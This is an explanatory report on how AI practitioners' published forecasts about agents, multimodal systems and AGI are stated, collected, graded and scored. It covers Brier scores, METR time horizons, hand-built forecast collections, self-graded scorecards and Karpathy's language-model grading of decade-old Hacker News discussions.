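# What AI Practitioners Predicted About Agents, Multimodal Systems and AGI, and What Happened

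## What was forecast and how a forecast is checked

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have made public forecasts about it since the 1950s, when the field got its name. Researchers, company founders, engineers and commentators have predicted when machines would translate, drive, write software or think as well as a person, and a few have bet money on their forecasts. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so those forecasts can now be checked. The result depends a good deal on the exact wording, who decides whether a forecast came true, and which forecasts were collected.

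In this report, a practitioner is anyone who researches, builds or regularly writes about AI systems. The term excludes the general public, as well as professional forecasters, who predict many kinds of events and may know little about AI.

### Agents, multimodal systems and AGI

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. A system that searches airlines' sites, compares fares and books a ticket is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about fares is not. *AI predictions for 2027*, the public scorecard of the annual State of AI Report, includes a typical agent forecast from 2025. The forecast was that within a year, a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from "agentic checkout", and advertising spending tied to AI agents would reach $5 billion.

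A multimodal system takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. The same scorecard includes a failed forecast that a "real-time generative video game", in which a model produces the scenes during play, would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The review's 2026 edition also has a forecast about AGI, which reads in full, "AGI 2027." The cognitive scientist and commentator Gary Marcus disagreed, writing in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." Unless the two sides agree on what AGI means, both could claim at the end of 2027 to have been right.

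Forecasters might well not agree on what AGI means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that by its own account was largely drafted by language models, lists eight definitions in use. Surveys of AI researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues note that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for a less demanding standard, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

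### What makes a forecast checkable

The State of AI Report (2026) aims to give each of its forecasts "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". A forecast also needs a judge to decide whether it came true. On forecasting platforms, the judge's ruling, made under criteria published beforehand, is called resolution.

Under the *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, one of the larger forecasting platforms, the writer of a question should define every term, name a source for the answer, and state what happens if that source stops publishing. Only the platform's administrators, not the writer, may resolve the question. The guidelines also include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened.

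"Agents will transform work next year" fails that test. The clairvoyant would have to ask which agents, whose work, and how much change amounts to a transformation. A checkable version, written in late 2026, might run as follows:

> In 2027, at least ten of the top fifty companies on the 2026 Fortune 500 list will state in an annual report, regulatory filing or earnings call that AI agents close more than half of their customer-service requests without human involvement. If fewer than ten do so, the forecast is wrong. Both sides choose an outside judge before January 2027, and the judge rules by the end of January 2028.

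The forecast covers only customer service, so it could fail even if law firms changed drastically. It also depends on what companies choose to disclose, since it counts as a no if they disclose nothing. Metaculus advises writers with a broad theme to ask several narrow questions about it, which helps more with the limited scope than with the dependence on disclosure.

Loose wording can make a bet hard to settle even when both parties want a fair result. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms did not define "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", so the parties needed an arbiter.

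The retailer forecast shows how much a verdict can depend on one definition. The software company Salesforce attributed about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025 to the influence of AI and agents, according to the State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*. Influence means that a model helped somebody decide what to buy. No major retailer had published a separate figure for agentic checkout, in which the agent completes the purchase. A lenient judge could have counted influence and called the forecast a success. The other half of the forecast, on advertising, had no public tracker. The published verdict was a miss because nobody had established either number, which is a weaker finding than that both numbers were too low.

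The State of AI Report team grades its own predictions, publishes a reason for each verdict, and tells readers to treat its "partials" with suspicion. A partial, worth half a point, goes to a forecast that got the direction right but missed a specific condition. The team can also be generous with full hits. It had predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. It counted this as a hit, citing one song that had "already" done so and another that reached number 27 in Germany. The German chart position meets neither condition, and a song that had already succeeded is odd evidence for a prediction about the following year.

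In 2023 the same team predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded that prediction a miss in 2024 and later described it as "overtaken by events". The grade is still right, even if the deadline looks harsh, because a forecast that something will happen can never fail without one.

### Probabilities, median dates and the Brier score

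Many forecasters give odds. *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of forecasts on Substack, gives a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027, AI agents will be able to do software engineering tasks that take humans eight hours or more, with a success rate of at least 50%. The forecast is to be checked against evaluations by METR, a research organisation that measures what agents can do, "and/or other publicly available evaluations". It includes nearly all the details needed to check it, but the wording leaves unclear whose result counts if METR and another evaluator disagree.

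Someone forecasting a date spreads the probability over a range of years. Suppose an engineer gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Her median date is 2033. Headlines tend to shorten this to "AGI in 2033", which omits the 50% chance she gives to AGI arriving later or never. Her forecast would not be refuted if AGI arrived in 2028 or if it still had not arrived in 2034.

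The median of a group's forecasts is the middle one. If five people name 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2035, but the average is close to 2049 because the 2100 answer raises it. A group's median can therefore stay the same even when its earliest and latest forecasts change a lot.

The usual way to score a probability comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. The version in common use for yes-or-no events takes the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

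Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions. Suppose one practitioner gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 40%, and it happened. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Both did worse than a 50% forecast, which always scores 0.25. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16.

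Brier scores in older work can be twice as large because Brier added the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which gives a scale from 0 to 2, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. On that scale, the two practitioners score 1.62 and 0.72.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she rounds down to zero, it is 0.30, which is worse. Without squaring, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and she would do better by exaggerating her certainty.

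Squared probabilities are hard to picture. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. An index of 70% does not mean that the forecaster got 70% of the questions right. They also claim that the index keeps the Brier score's reward for honest forecasts, but this is not true for a single question, where the index is just one minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

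A single score of 0.81, though poor, cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If she is, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance will happen, so some of these events should come true. Ten such forecasts are still too few to judge her calibration, because two or more of the events will happen about a quarter of the time if they are independent. Van Gelder (2015) gives the same warning about luck in tiny datasets in *Brier score composition*. Forecasts about AI are even harder to check because one burst of progress can settle a dozen related questions the same way, in which case they provide little more information than one question.

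Calibration alone is also a weak test. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten days. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which separated likely wet days from likely dry ones, scored 0.19. A score means little without a baseline like this one, since someone who predicts every year that nothing unusual will happen can score very well. Scores on different questions can't be compared directly.

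### Test scores, real work and sales

The claim that agents will handle customer refunds by the end of 2027 could mean three different things. It could mean that an agent will resolve 90% of the sample cases in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with known answers. It could mean that agents will perform reliably in real work, with missing receipts, angry customers and occasional fraud, where failing in one case out of ten may be far too many. Or it could be about adoption and revenue, meaning companies will buy the product and use it.

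A forecast can be right about benchmark scores but wrong about reliability and sales. Companies sometimes buy agents that do not work very well, and they may reject excellent ones because of objections from their lawyers. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment and its effect on society. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

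Many forecasts about agents use the time horizon, a measure that can be confusing because it falls between a test score and a statement about work. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, so one can estimate the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, which is called its 50% time horizon.

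The 80% horizon comes from the same data but requires a higher success rate, so it is shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes "quite a gap" between the two. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. The shorter horizons are more relevant to an employer who needs work done correctly nearly every time.

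The hours in a time horizon are the time a human expert would need for the task. The agent may finish much sooner, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that it can work unattended for eight hours, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out. Equal multiples of human time also do not represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed the METR data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

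### Which forecasts survive, and how people remember them

A selection effect is the distortion that arises when the forecasts in a collection are not typical of the forecasts people hold. Suppose ten of a hundred researchers expect agents to take over some occupation within a year, and eight of them post about it. Of the other ninety, who expect nothing so dramatic, nine post. Someone who collects all the posts will find that nearly half predict a takeover, although only a tenth of the researchers expect one. If that forecast fails, the collection will make the whole profession look wrong.

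Forecasts also depend on who is asked, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares four groups. Leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems first, but optimism about AI helped them get those jobs, and they need to raise money. Published researchers are a broader group with less of that bias, but skill at research is not the same as skill at forecasting. The people who answer AI questions on Metaculus seem unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters have top records in forecasting tournaments, but they mostly earned them by predicting near-term political events, and that skill may not carry over to a new technology decades ahead.

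Selective quotation can also make forecasters look more accurate than they were. The State of AI Report has a page of past predictions that "mattered because they anticipated a change", while its full scorecard includes the misses. Someone who quoted only the misses could make the same team look hopeless.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. People also tend to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were. Someone who gave image generators a 20% chance of some feat may recall, two years after the feat, having thought it quite likely. The bias also affects people who grade forecasts. A vague sentence from 2019 about machines that "understand pictures" seems prophetic to someone who has just used such a machine, but would have seemed wrong had the technology stalled. A dated text that nobody can edit protects against faulty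 memory, but a grader who already knows the outcome must still interpret vague wording.

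## Forecasts collected by hand from posts, interviews and reports

The simplest way to build a record of AI forecasts is to collect dated predictions from papers, interviews and social media posts, then grade them when those dates arrive. The forecasters need not agree to take part, so a collection can include company heads and commentators who would not fill in a survey. But the collector makes nearly all the decisions, and each one can distort the result.

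### From a post to a verdict

Where collectors look affects which forecasts they find. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database that the researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled by searching the literature back to the 1950s. Jessica Taylor, who posts a yearly collection on the forum LessWrong, saves forecasts as she comes across them and calls the result a "convenience sample". A literature search favours people who publish papers and books, while forecasts found on a social media feed tend to come from people whose posts spread. A reader of Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* suggested a script that would gather all the casual predictions of about a hundred leading AI influencers. The collection would then not depend on what the collector happened to see, but it could favour bold predictions, since these may have helped the influencers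 gain their following.

The next step is to pick statements, and Taylor prefers specific forecasts about the near future because she can grade them sooner. This is sensible, but people who expect little to happen next year seldom post a dated forecast saying so. Only 95 of the 257 predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database gave a date for human-level AI. Their paper also describes other kinds of prediction, such as the claim that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology. Someone who believes that has no reason to name a year, so a collection of dated forecasts will leave out many sceptics.

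The collector then has to copy the exact words, which guards against later edits, and set a deadline, which may take some guesswork. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked about the birth year of the last human who would ever grow up to be employable at intellectual labour, and suggested 2016 or 2020. Taylor's *2023 in AI predictions* lists this under December 2034. She got that year by adding 18 to 2016 or 14 to 2020, and she noted the uncertainty. If she had assumed that intellectual work starts at 22, after university, the deadline would have been 2038 or 2042.

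It can also be unclear whether a remark is a forecast. The same edition includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comment that "Everyone has gone from 30-50 years, to 3-5 years," which described other people's opinions. Taylor included such remarks for completeness but warned that the speakers might not share the views they described.

Most statements come without criteria for judging whether they were right, so the collector supplies the criteria. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that evidence could test. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with a weaker claim, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with them. The weaker claim is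 easier to check and more likely to be true, but a grader who marked it correct would be giving Lucas credit for a claim he did not make. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that authors may reject these rewritten conclusions, and they warn against using the method to strengthen a favoured argument or weaken a disliked one.

Forecasts with short deadlines come due first, so for years the graded forecasts in a collection will come mostly from people who made short-term predictions. A collector may also lose interest before the long-term forecasts come due. Taylor sets an email reminder for each forecast's date to avoid forgetting it.

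Grading is subject to the hindsight bias described earlier, and it often discards information about how confident the forecaster was. Aidan McLau, one of the forecasters in Taylor's 2025 edition, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, and Taylor marked the forecast false, the same grade it would have received if McLau had been certain. On the Brier score, where lower is better, his forecast would get 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast but much better than the 1.0 for a 100% forecast.

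### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's paper was an early attempt to do this on a large scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, supplied the database. To compare the 95 dated predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called the median estimate for human-level AI. He used these rules:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
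- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he took that year.
- If the source reported the opinions of several experts, he took the middle one.
- If the predictor gave a date only for something less or more capable than human-level AI, he took that date unchanged.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, since they could describe a range or an end date. Armstrong and Sotala published their data and invited readers to calculate their own medians.

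The predicted dates varied widely. Predictions were often fifty years apart, and seven fell after 2100. But of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts (39%). This cluster is the evidence behind the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. It is suggestive, but Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence, since about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the cluster.

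Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They had expected the predictions to be poor, because people develop good judgement on tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and almost nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. They compared the whole set with 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them made before AI funding and interest slumped in the 1980s and 1990s. The failed predictions looked ahead by much the same range of years as the whole set, which they took as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors.

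That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the failed predictions necessarily exclude many long-range forecasts. A prediction made in 1970 for 2030, for example, could not yet have failed by 2012. Also, until human-level AI arrives, every expired prediction of its arrival is a failure, so a list of them would look the same whether AI was ten years away or two hundred. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also points out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is not the same as comparing old ones with new ones.

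The paper's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates, but this rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data recorded how each person had reached their prediction, but not whether they were an expert. One of the options was "expert authority", and exactly 62 entries had that label, the same as the number of experts in the paper. The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion, while experts who used a model or an argument fell into the other group. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

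AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how its researchers cut the 95 entries to 65. They removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, and some that were not about general AI. They also removed large surveys that the original had counted as single predictions, and added a few missing statements.

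Armstrong and AI Impacts also interpreted the dates differently. Under Armstrong's rules, predictions that AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" are dated some fifty years apart, though they may well mean the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the latest year by which a statement implied that AI was unlikely to exist, and the earliest by which it implied that AI was likely to exist. For the same statements, the medians of these years were 2033 and 2037 respectively, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules.

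Predictions differed according to the predictor's field. The table combines AI Impacts' medians with a breakdown that Armstrong contributed to Grace's post.

| Group | Median date, statements since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

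The groups are small, with only 13 statements since 2000 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers and six in each of the remaining groups. Still, the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers suggests that a predictor's background makes a difference. It doesn't show which group is right. People who work on AGI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought AGI was close.

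A weaker form of the cluster remained. Armstrong concluded that every group except "others" still tended to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts found that statements from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the wait it gave. This is less striking because most of the statements were made within twenty years of one another. The six statements from before 1980 were an exception. All of them gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time.

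### Jessica Taylor's yearly collections

The forecasts in Taylor's collections are for much nearer dates, so they can fail for reasons other than the absence of AGI. Two forecasts in the first edition, from 2023, were due in 2024, and both forecasters conceded they had been wrong.

A commenter on that edition complained that it concentrated on people who expected AGI soon and left out the many who did not. Taylor replied that long timelines seemed to her the default view, so they stood out less, and that many people around her were making specific claims about short ones. She then added two sceptical forecasts she had found herself and three that readers suggested. These five, all for 2043 or later, are the only forecasts in the 2023 collection for dates beyond 2040.

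The commenter also pointed out that confident sceptics can be as wrong as enthusiasts. If AGI arrived in 2027, everyone who had given it less than a 1% chance of arriving by then would have made a serious error, and a collection that left out their forecasts would have no record of it.

The 2025 edition grades 12 forecasts about 2025. One dates from 2023, five from 2024 and six from 2025 itself.

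| Forecaster | Forecast about 2025 | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | Language models will still fail some puzzle that is easy for people and close to a given word puzzle | False |
| teortaxesTex | A model about as good as OpenAI's o3 can run in 256 GB of graphics memory by the third quarter | False, but close |
| Jack Gallagher | "We" will mostly have stopped using Adam, a standard algorithm for training models | Partially correct |
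| Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that an o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | False |
| Victor Taelin | His company will have AGI, defined as proving theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | False |
| Gary Marcus | No single system will manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | Correct |
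| Dario Amodei | AI will be writing 90% of code within three to six months | False in the relevant sense |
| @kimmonismus | With six months of improvement, the agent Manus will replace half of white-collar jobs | False |
| Miles Brundage | AI capable of causing a very serious incident will arrive | Likely false |
| Testingthewaters | A small model that learns continuously will match GPT-4 within six months | False |
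| @chatgpt21 | A model will score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions | False |

Taylor therefore graded one forecast correct, one partly correct and ten false, mostly false or likely false. In nine of those ten, the forecaster expected more than she thinks happened. The tenth was her own, and she wrote that she had underestimated language models, especially the newer ones that reason at length before answering. Marcus, a well-known sceptic, made the one forecast she graded correct.

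Some forecasts are easy to grade. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam that Taylor found was 37.2%, about half of what @chatgpt21 had predicted. Other verdicts depend on the grader's judgment. For example, whether Amodei's forecast came true depends on what counts as code written by AI.

Taylor's grade for teortaxesTex's forecast is open to dispute. Taylor judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.1 model scored below o3, and that V3.2 scored about the same as o3 but came out one quarter late. "False, but close" is a fair description, though the State of AI Report would probably have called the forecast a partial, since the direction was right and one condition failed. teortaxesTex also wrote only that "we can have" such a model, depending mainly on whether DeepSeek had the computing power and the political will to release one. On that reading, a late release doesn't refute the forecast.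 But the forecast also set limits on memory and speed, and a stricter grader might have found a second miss there, since Taylor mentioned neither limit when explaining the verdict.

Brundage's forecast is even harder to grade. He said that AI capabilities which "could cause" an incident with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive in 2025. Taylor graded this "likely false" because she saw no strong indication that they had. But the forecast was about what systems could do, and a system might have a dangerous ability for months before anyone used it or tested for it, so the news alone can't settle the question. "Unclear" might have been a better grade, though Brundage is responsible for making a claim this hard to check.

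Giving teortaxesTex half credit and dropping Brundage's forecast changes the tally to one correct, two partly correct and eight false, which is still a poor record. The selection of the 12 forecasts is a bigger problem. Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Her tally is good evidence that striking near-term forecasts of this kind usually fail, but much weaker evidence about what practitioners in general expected of 2025.

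### Forecasters who grade themselves

Some forecasters publish a complete list in advance and later review every forecast on it, so a collector can't choose which ones to include. The largest example with yearly deadlines is the State of AI Report. Its 69 graded forecasts include 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its forecasts concern unlikely events, such as a particular deal collapsing or a particular sum changing hands within a year.

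With half credit for partials, yearly scores range from 44% for the 2018 forecasts to 75% for the 2019 forecasts. The latest round had two hits, five partials and three misses, which gives a score of 45%, or 20% if only full hits count. Partials made up 8 of the first 59 verdicts and 5 of the last 10, so the headline figure now depends more on these doubtful verdicts.

An analysis of the forecasts from 2018 to 2024 also breaks them down by topic. With half credit for partly correct forecasts, the team scored 75% on industry (adoption, products and what companies do), 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. According to the analysis, the team predicts what builders will do better than what dealmakers or governments will do. But the investment score is based on only four forecasts, and it would have matched the research score if one of the two misses had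 been a hit.

The labels are also somewhat arbitrary. Forecasts that investors would lose interest in humanoid robots and that start-ups working on language would raise over $100 million count as industry, while three others about money raised or invested count as safety or geopolitics. Moving all five to investment gives that category nine forecasts and a score of 44%, and raises industry's score to 81%. Investment forecasts therefore still score lower than industry ones under a fairer grouping. This makes sense because a forecast about a transaction usually needs a particular buyer, size and date, whereas one about products can often come true through any of several companies.

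The team attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2018 it predicted that within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. That didn't happen in time, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Other misses came from expecting too little. The team predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025.

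Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976 and founded several robot companies, chose much longer deadlines. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Each prediction takes one of three forms. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by 2028, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. He marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

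In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. One success was his prediction that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. He credits this success to large language models, which became famous in 2023 and grew out of a 2017 paper. He says he had no idea that it would be language models, and a year earlier had thought it might be a different approach. The prediction was vague enough to come true anyway, and counting it as correct requires treating language models, which are deep learning systems, as something beyond deep learning.

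Brooks was more clearly wrong when he predicted that by 2025 companies would deploy a conversational agent that kept long-term context and did not fall into repetitive patterns. He thinks chatbots now avoid repetitive patterns but don't keep long-term context, because they cannot update their memory beyond the text in front of them, so he marked himself too optimistic. A grader who counted saved notes from earlier conversations as long-term context might have judged the prediction less harshly.

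The latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), appeared in mid-2026. Brooks graded seven more predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before their time was up, which leaves 19 open, five of them of the "not in my lifetime" kind. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of America's 100 biggest cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Brooks is very probably right, but he counted a very likely outcome as certain, and his other early verdicts have the same weakness.

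Most of these predictions are that something will not happen before a certain year, so they are correct even if it never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. They made up less than 8.5% in 2025, and he calls the prediction both "solid" and "probably wildly optimistic". A score based on such forecasts shows that he avoided the excessive optimism of company heads, who were promising far more in 2018, but not that he knew when things would happen.

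### Bullish forecasters and lenient graders

Taylor suspected that bold near-term forecasts come from unusually bullish people. One can test this by asking similar people who did not volunteer a forecast. AI Impacts did roughly this with seven surveys, comparing the median answer in each with public statements by people from similar groups. It concluded that the survey dates were later by about a decade, as one would expect if people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

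The seven individual comparisons are less consistent. In three, the survey answers gave later dates than the public statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In another three they fell within the range of the public statements, and in one they were two years earlier. The 23-year gap rests on very few public statements. But the method may hide part of the difference. One set of interviews appears on both sides of the comparison, which makes the two sides more alike. A public statement can also give a later date than the speaker's median, since somebody who agrees that AI will exist by 2060 may expect it by 2040.

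According to AI Impacts, the six public statements from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but the 63 researchers whom the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s were more cautious. The famous quotations therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

So the objection is probably correct for dates of human-level AI, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The decade can't be applied to forecasts about next year's models, because these data include no comparison for them. The exchange under Taylor's 2023 edition also shows that a collector can add her own bias, because Taylor and her readers found five sceptical forecasts as soon as they looked.

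Not every overestimate came from an optimist, however. Brooks was a sceptic by the standards of 2018 and still expected too much. For example, he predicted that by about 2025 a laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door. His forecasts were mostly about robots, cars and rockets, where progress needs hardware, safety approval and money, so his record is weaker evidence about software.

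The charge that people grade themselves leniently has some support in the State of AI Report's scorecard. Besides the chart song discussed earlier, at least four of its hits look generous under its own rules:

- A forecast said that a small image model would match the best accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model cited reached 89.53% with about a fifth.
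- A forecast said that "we see the first 10 trillion parameter model". The evidence was that Microsoft had demonstrated training at up to 32 trillion parameters, which need not mean that anyone had finished such a model.
- A forecast said that agents would beat humans in large and rich game environments using a particular method. The evidence was that two systems "make progress in this direction".
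- A forecast said that a large AI company would acquire or build a company making chips for running AI models. The evidence was reported fundraising by OpenAI's chief executive and chip design at large cloud companies.

The team says that it never edits a forecast's original wording after publication, but according to a note beside the verdict in the last case, the 2024 edition broadened that forecast to "acquires or builds".

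Counting these four hits and the song as partial hits lowers the success rate from 48% to 41% for full hits, and from 57% to 54% with half credit for partial hits. Counting all five as misses lowers the second figure to 50%. Lenient grading therefore adds a few points to the success rate, but it cannot explain the gap with Taylor's list, where one forecast in 12 was fully correct. The two lists differ more in content, since the State of AI Report includes cautious forecasts as well as bold ones. Three of its hits were forecasts of little change: rivals would not weaken the chipmaker NVIDIA's position, self-driving cars would largely remain in development, and global AI governance would make limited progress.

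Forecasters who grade their own predictions can also do so too early. The State of AI Report gave a grade of "partial" to its forecast that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 American elections, because it published before the November vote. The forecast may deserve a higher grade once the results are known.

Brooks's grading has a different weakness. His category "hemming and hawing" covers achievements that look like what he said would take much longer but fall short of what companies had promised. This lets him claim accuracy when most people would say that the event had happened. His main example is Waymo's taxis, because remote staff advise the cars and gig workers close doors that passengers left open. For the fifty-city forecast, he agreed to count cars with remote helpers. But he had also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would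 offer a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. If cars with remote helpers count, Waymo's service already seems to have proved that forecast too pessimistic.

Forecasters can reduce the temptation to grade themselves generously by admitting doubt or letting someone else judge. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* sorts forecasts its author made in January 2024 into correct, incorrect and unclear. One correct forecast was that publicly available browser assistants would still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised for more than 30 seconds. Marking a forecast unclear is more honest than forcing a verdict, though a forecaster could also use the category to hide failures.

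A forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence answered a survey in December 2024. Another organisation, Sage, wrote the questions and published the resolutions, so neither she nor anyone collecting forecasts could choose the questions afterwards, and she did not have to interpret her own words. She found that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores in 2025 and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

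## Old online discussions graded by language models

A hand-collected list contains only the forecasts that somebody noticed and thought worth keeping. A language model can read a whole discussion, including the replies nobody would have quoted, for a few cents. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, tried this in December 2025 on Hacker News, a forum where users vote on and discuss links about technology. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes how he came across the forum's front page from exactly ten years earlier, began grading the comments in his head, and then decided that a language model might do it better.

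### From front page to grade

Karpathy's program took the 30 articles on the front page for each of the 31 days of December 2015. For each article it downloaded the text and the full comment thread, put both into a prompt, and sent the prompt to GPT-5.1 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents per discussion. Each prompt asked for six things:

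1. a brief summary of the article and the discussion
2. an account of what happened to the topic afterwards
3. awards for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments
4. anything else fun or notable
5. grades for particular people, "considering what happened"
6. a score from 0 to 10 for how interesting the article and the look back at it were

The sample answer in Karpathy's prompt had grades ranging from A+ to F, but he did not define them. He gave the model the whole discussion and left it to select whom to grade, without telling it to skip people who had made no prediction or to grade everyone who had made one.

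The program then gathered the grades for each account and ranked the accounts by what Karpathy calls an "imdb-style score". IMDb, the film database, mixes a film's own ratings with an overall average so that a film with very few votes cannot top its chart. The published scores fit this formula, with an A counted as 4, an A+ as 4.3 and an A− as 3.7:

Score = (sum of the account's grades + 3 × 3.07) / (number of grades + 3)

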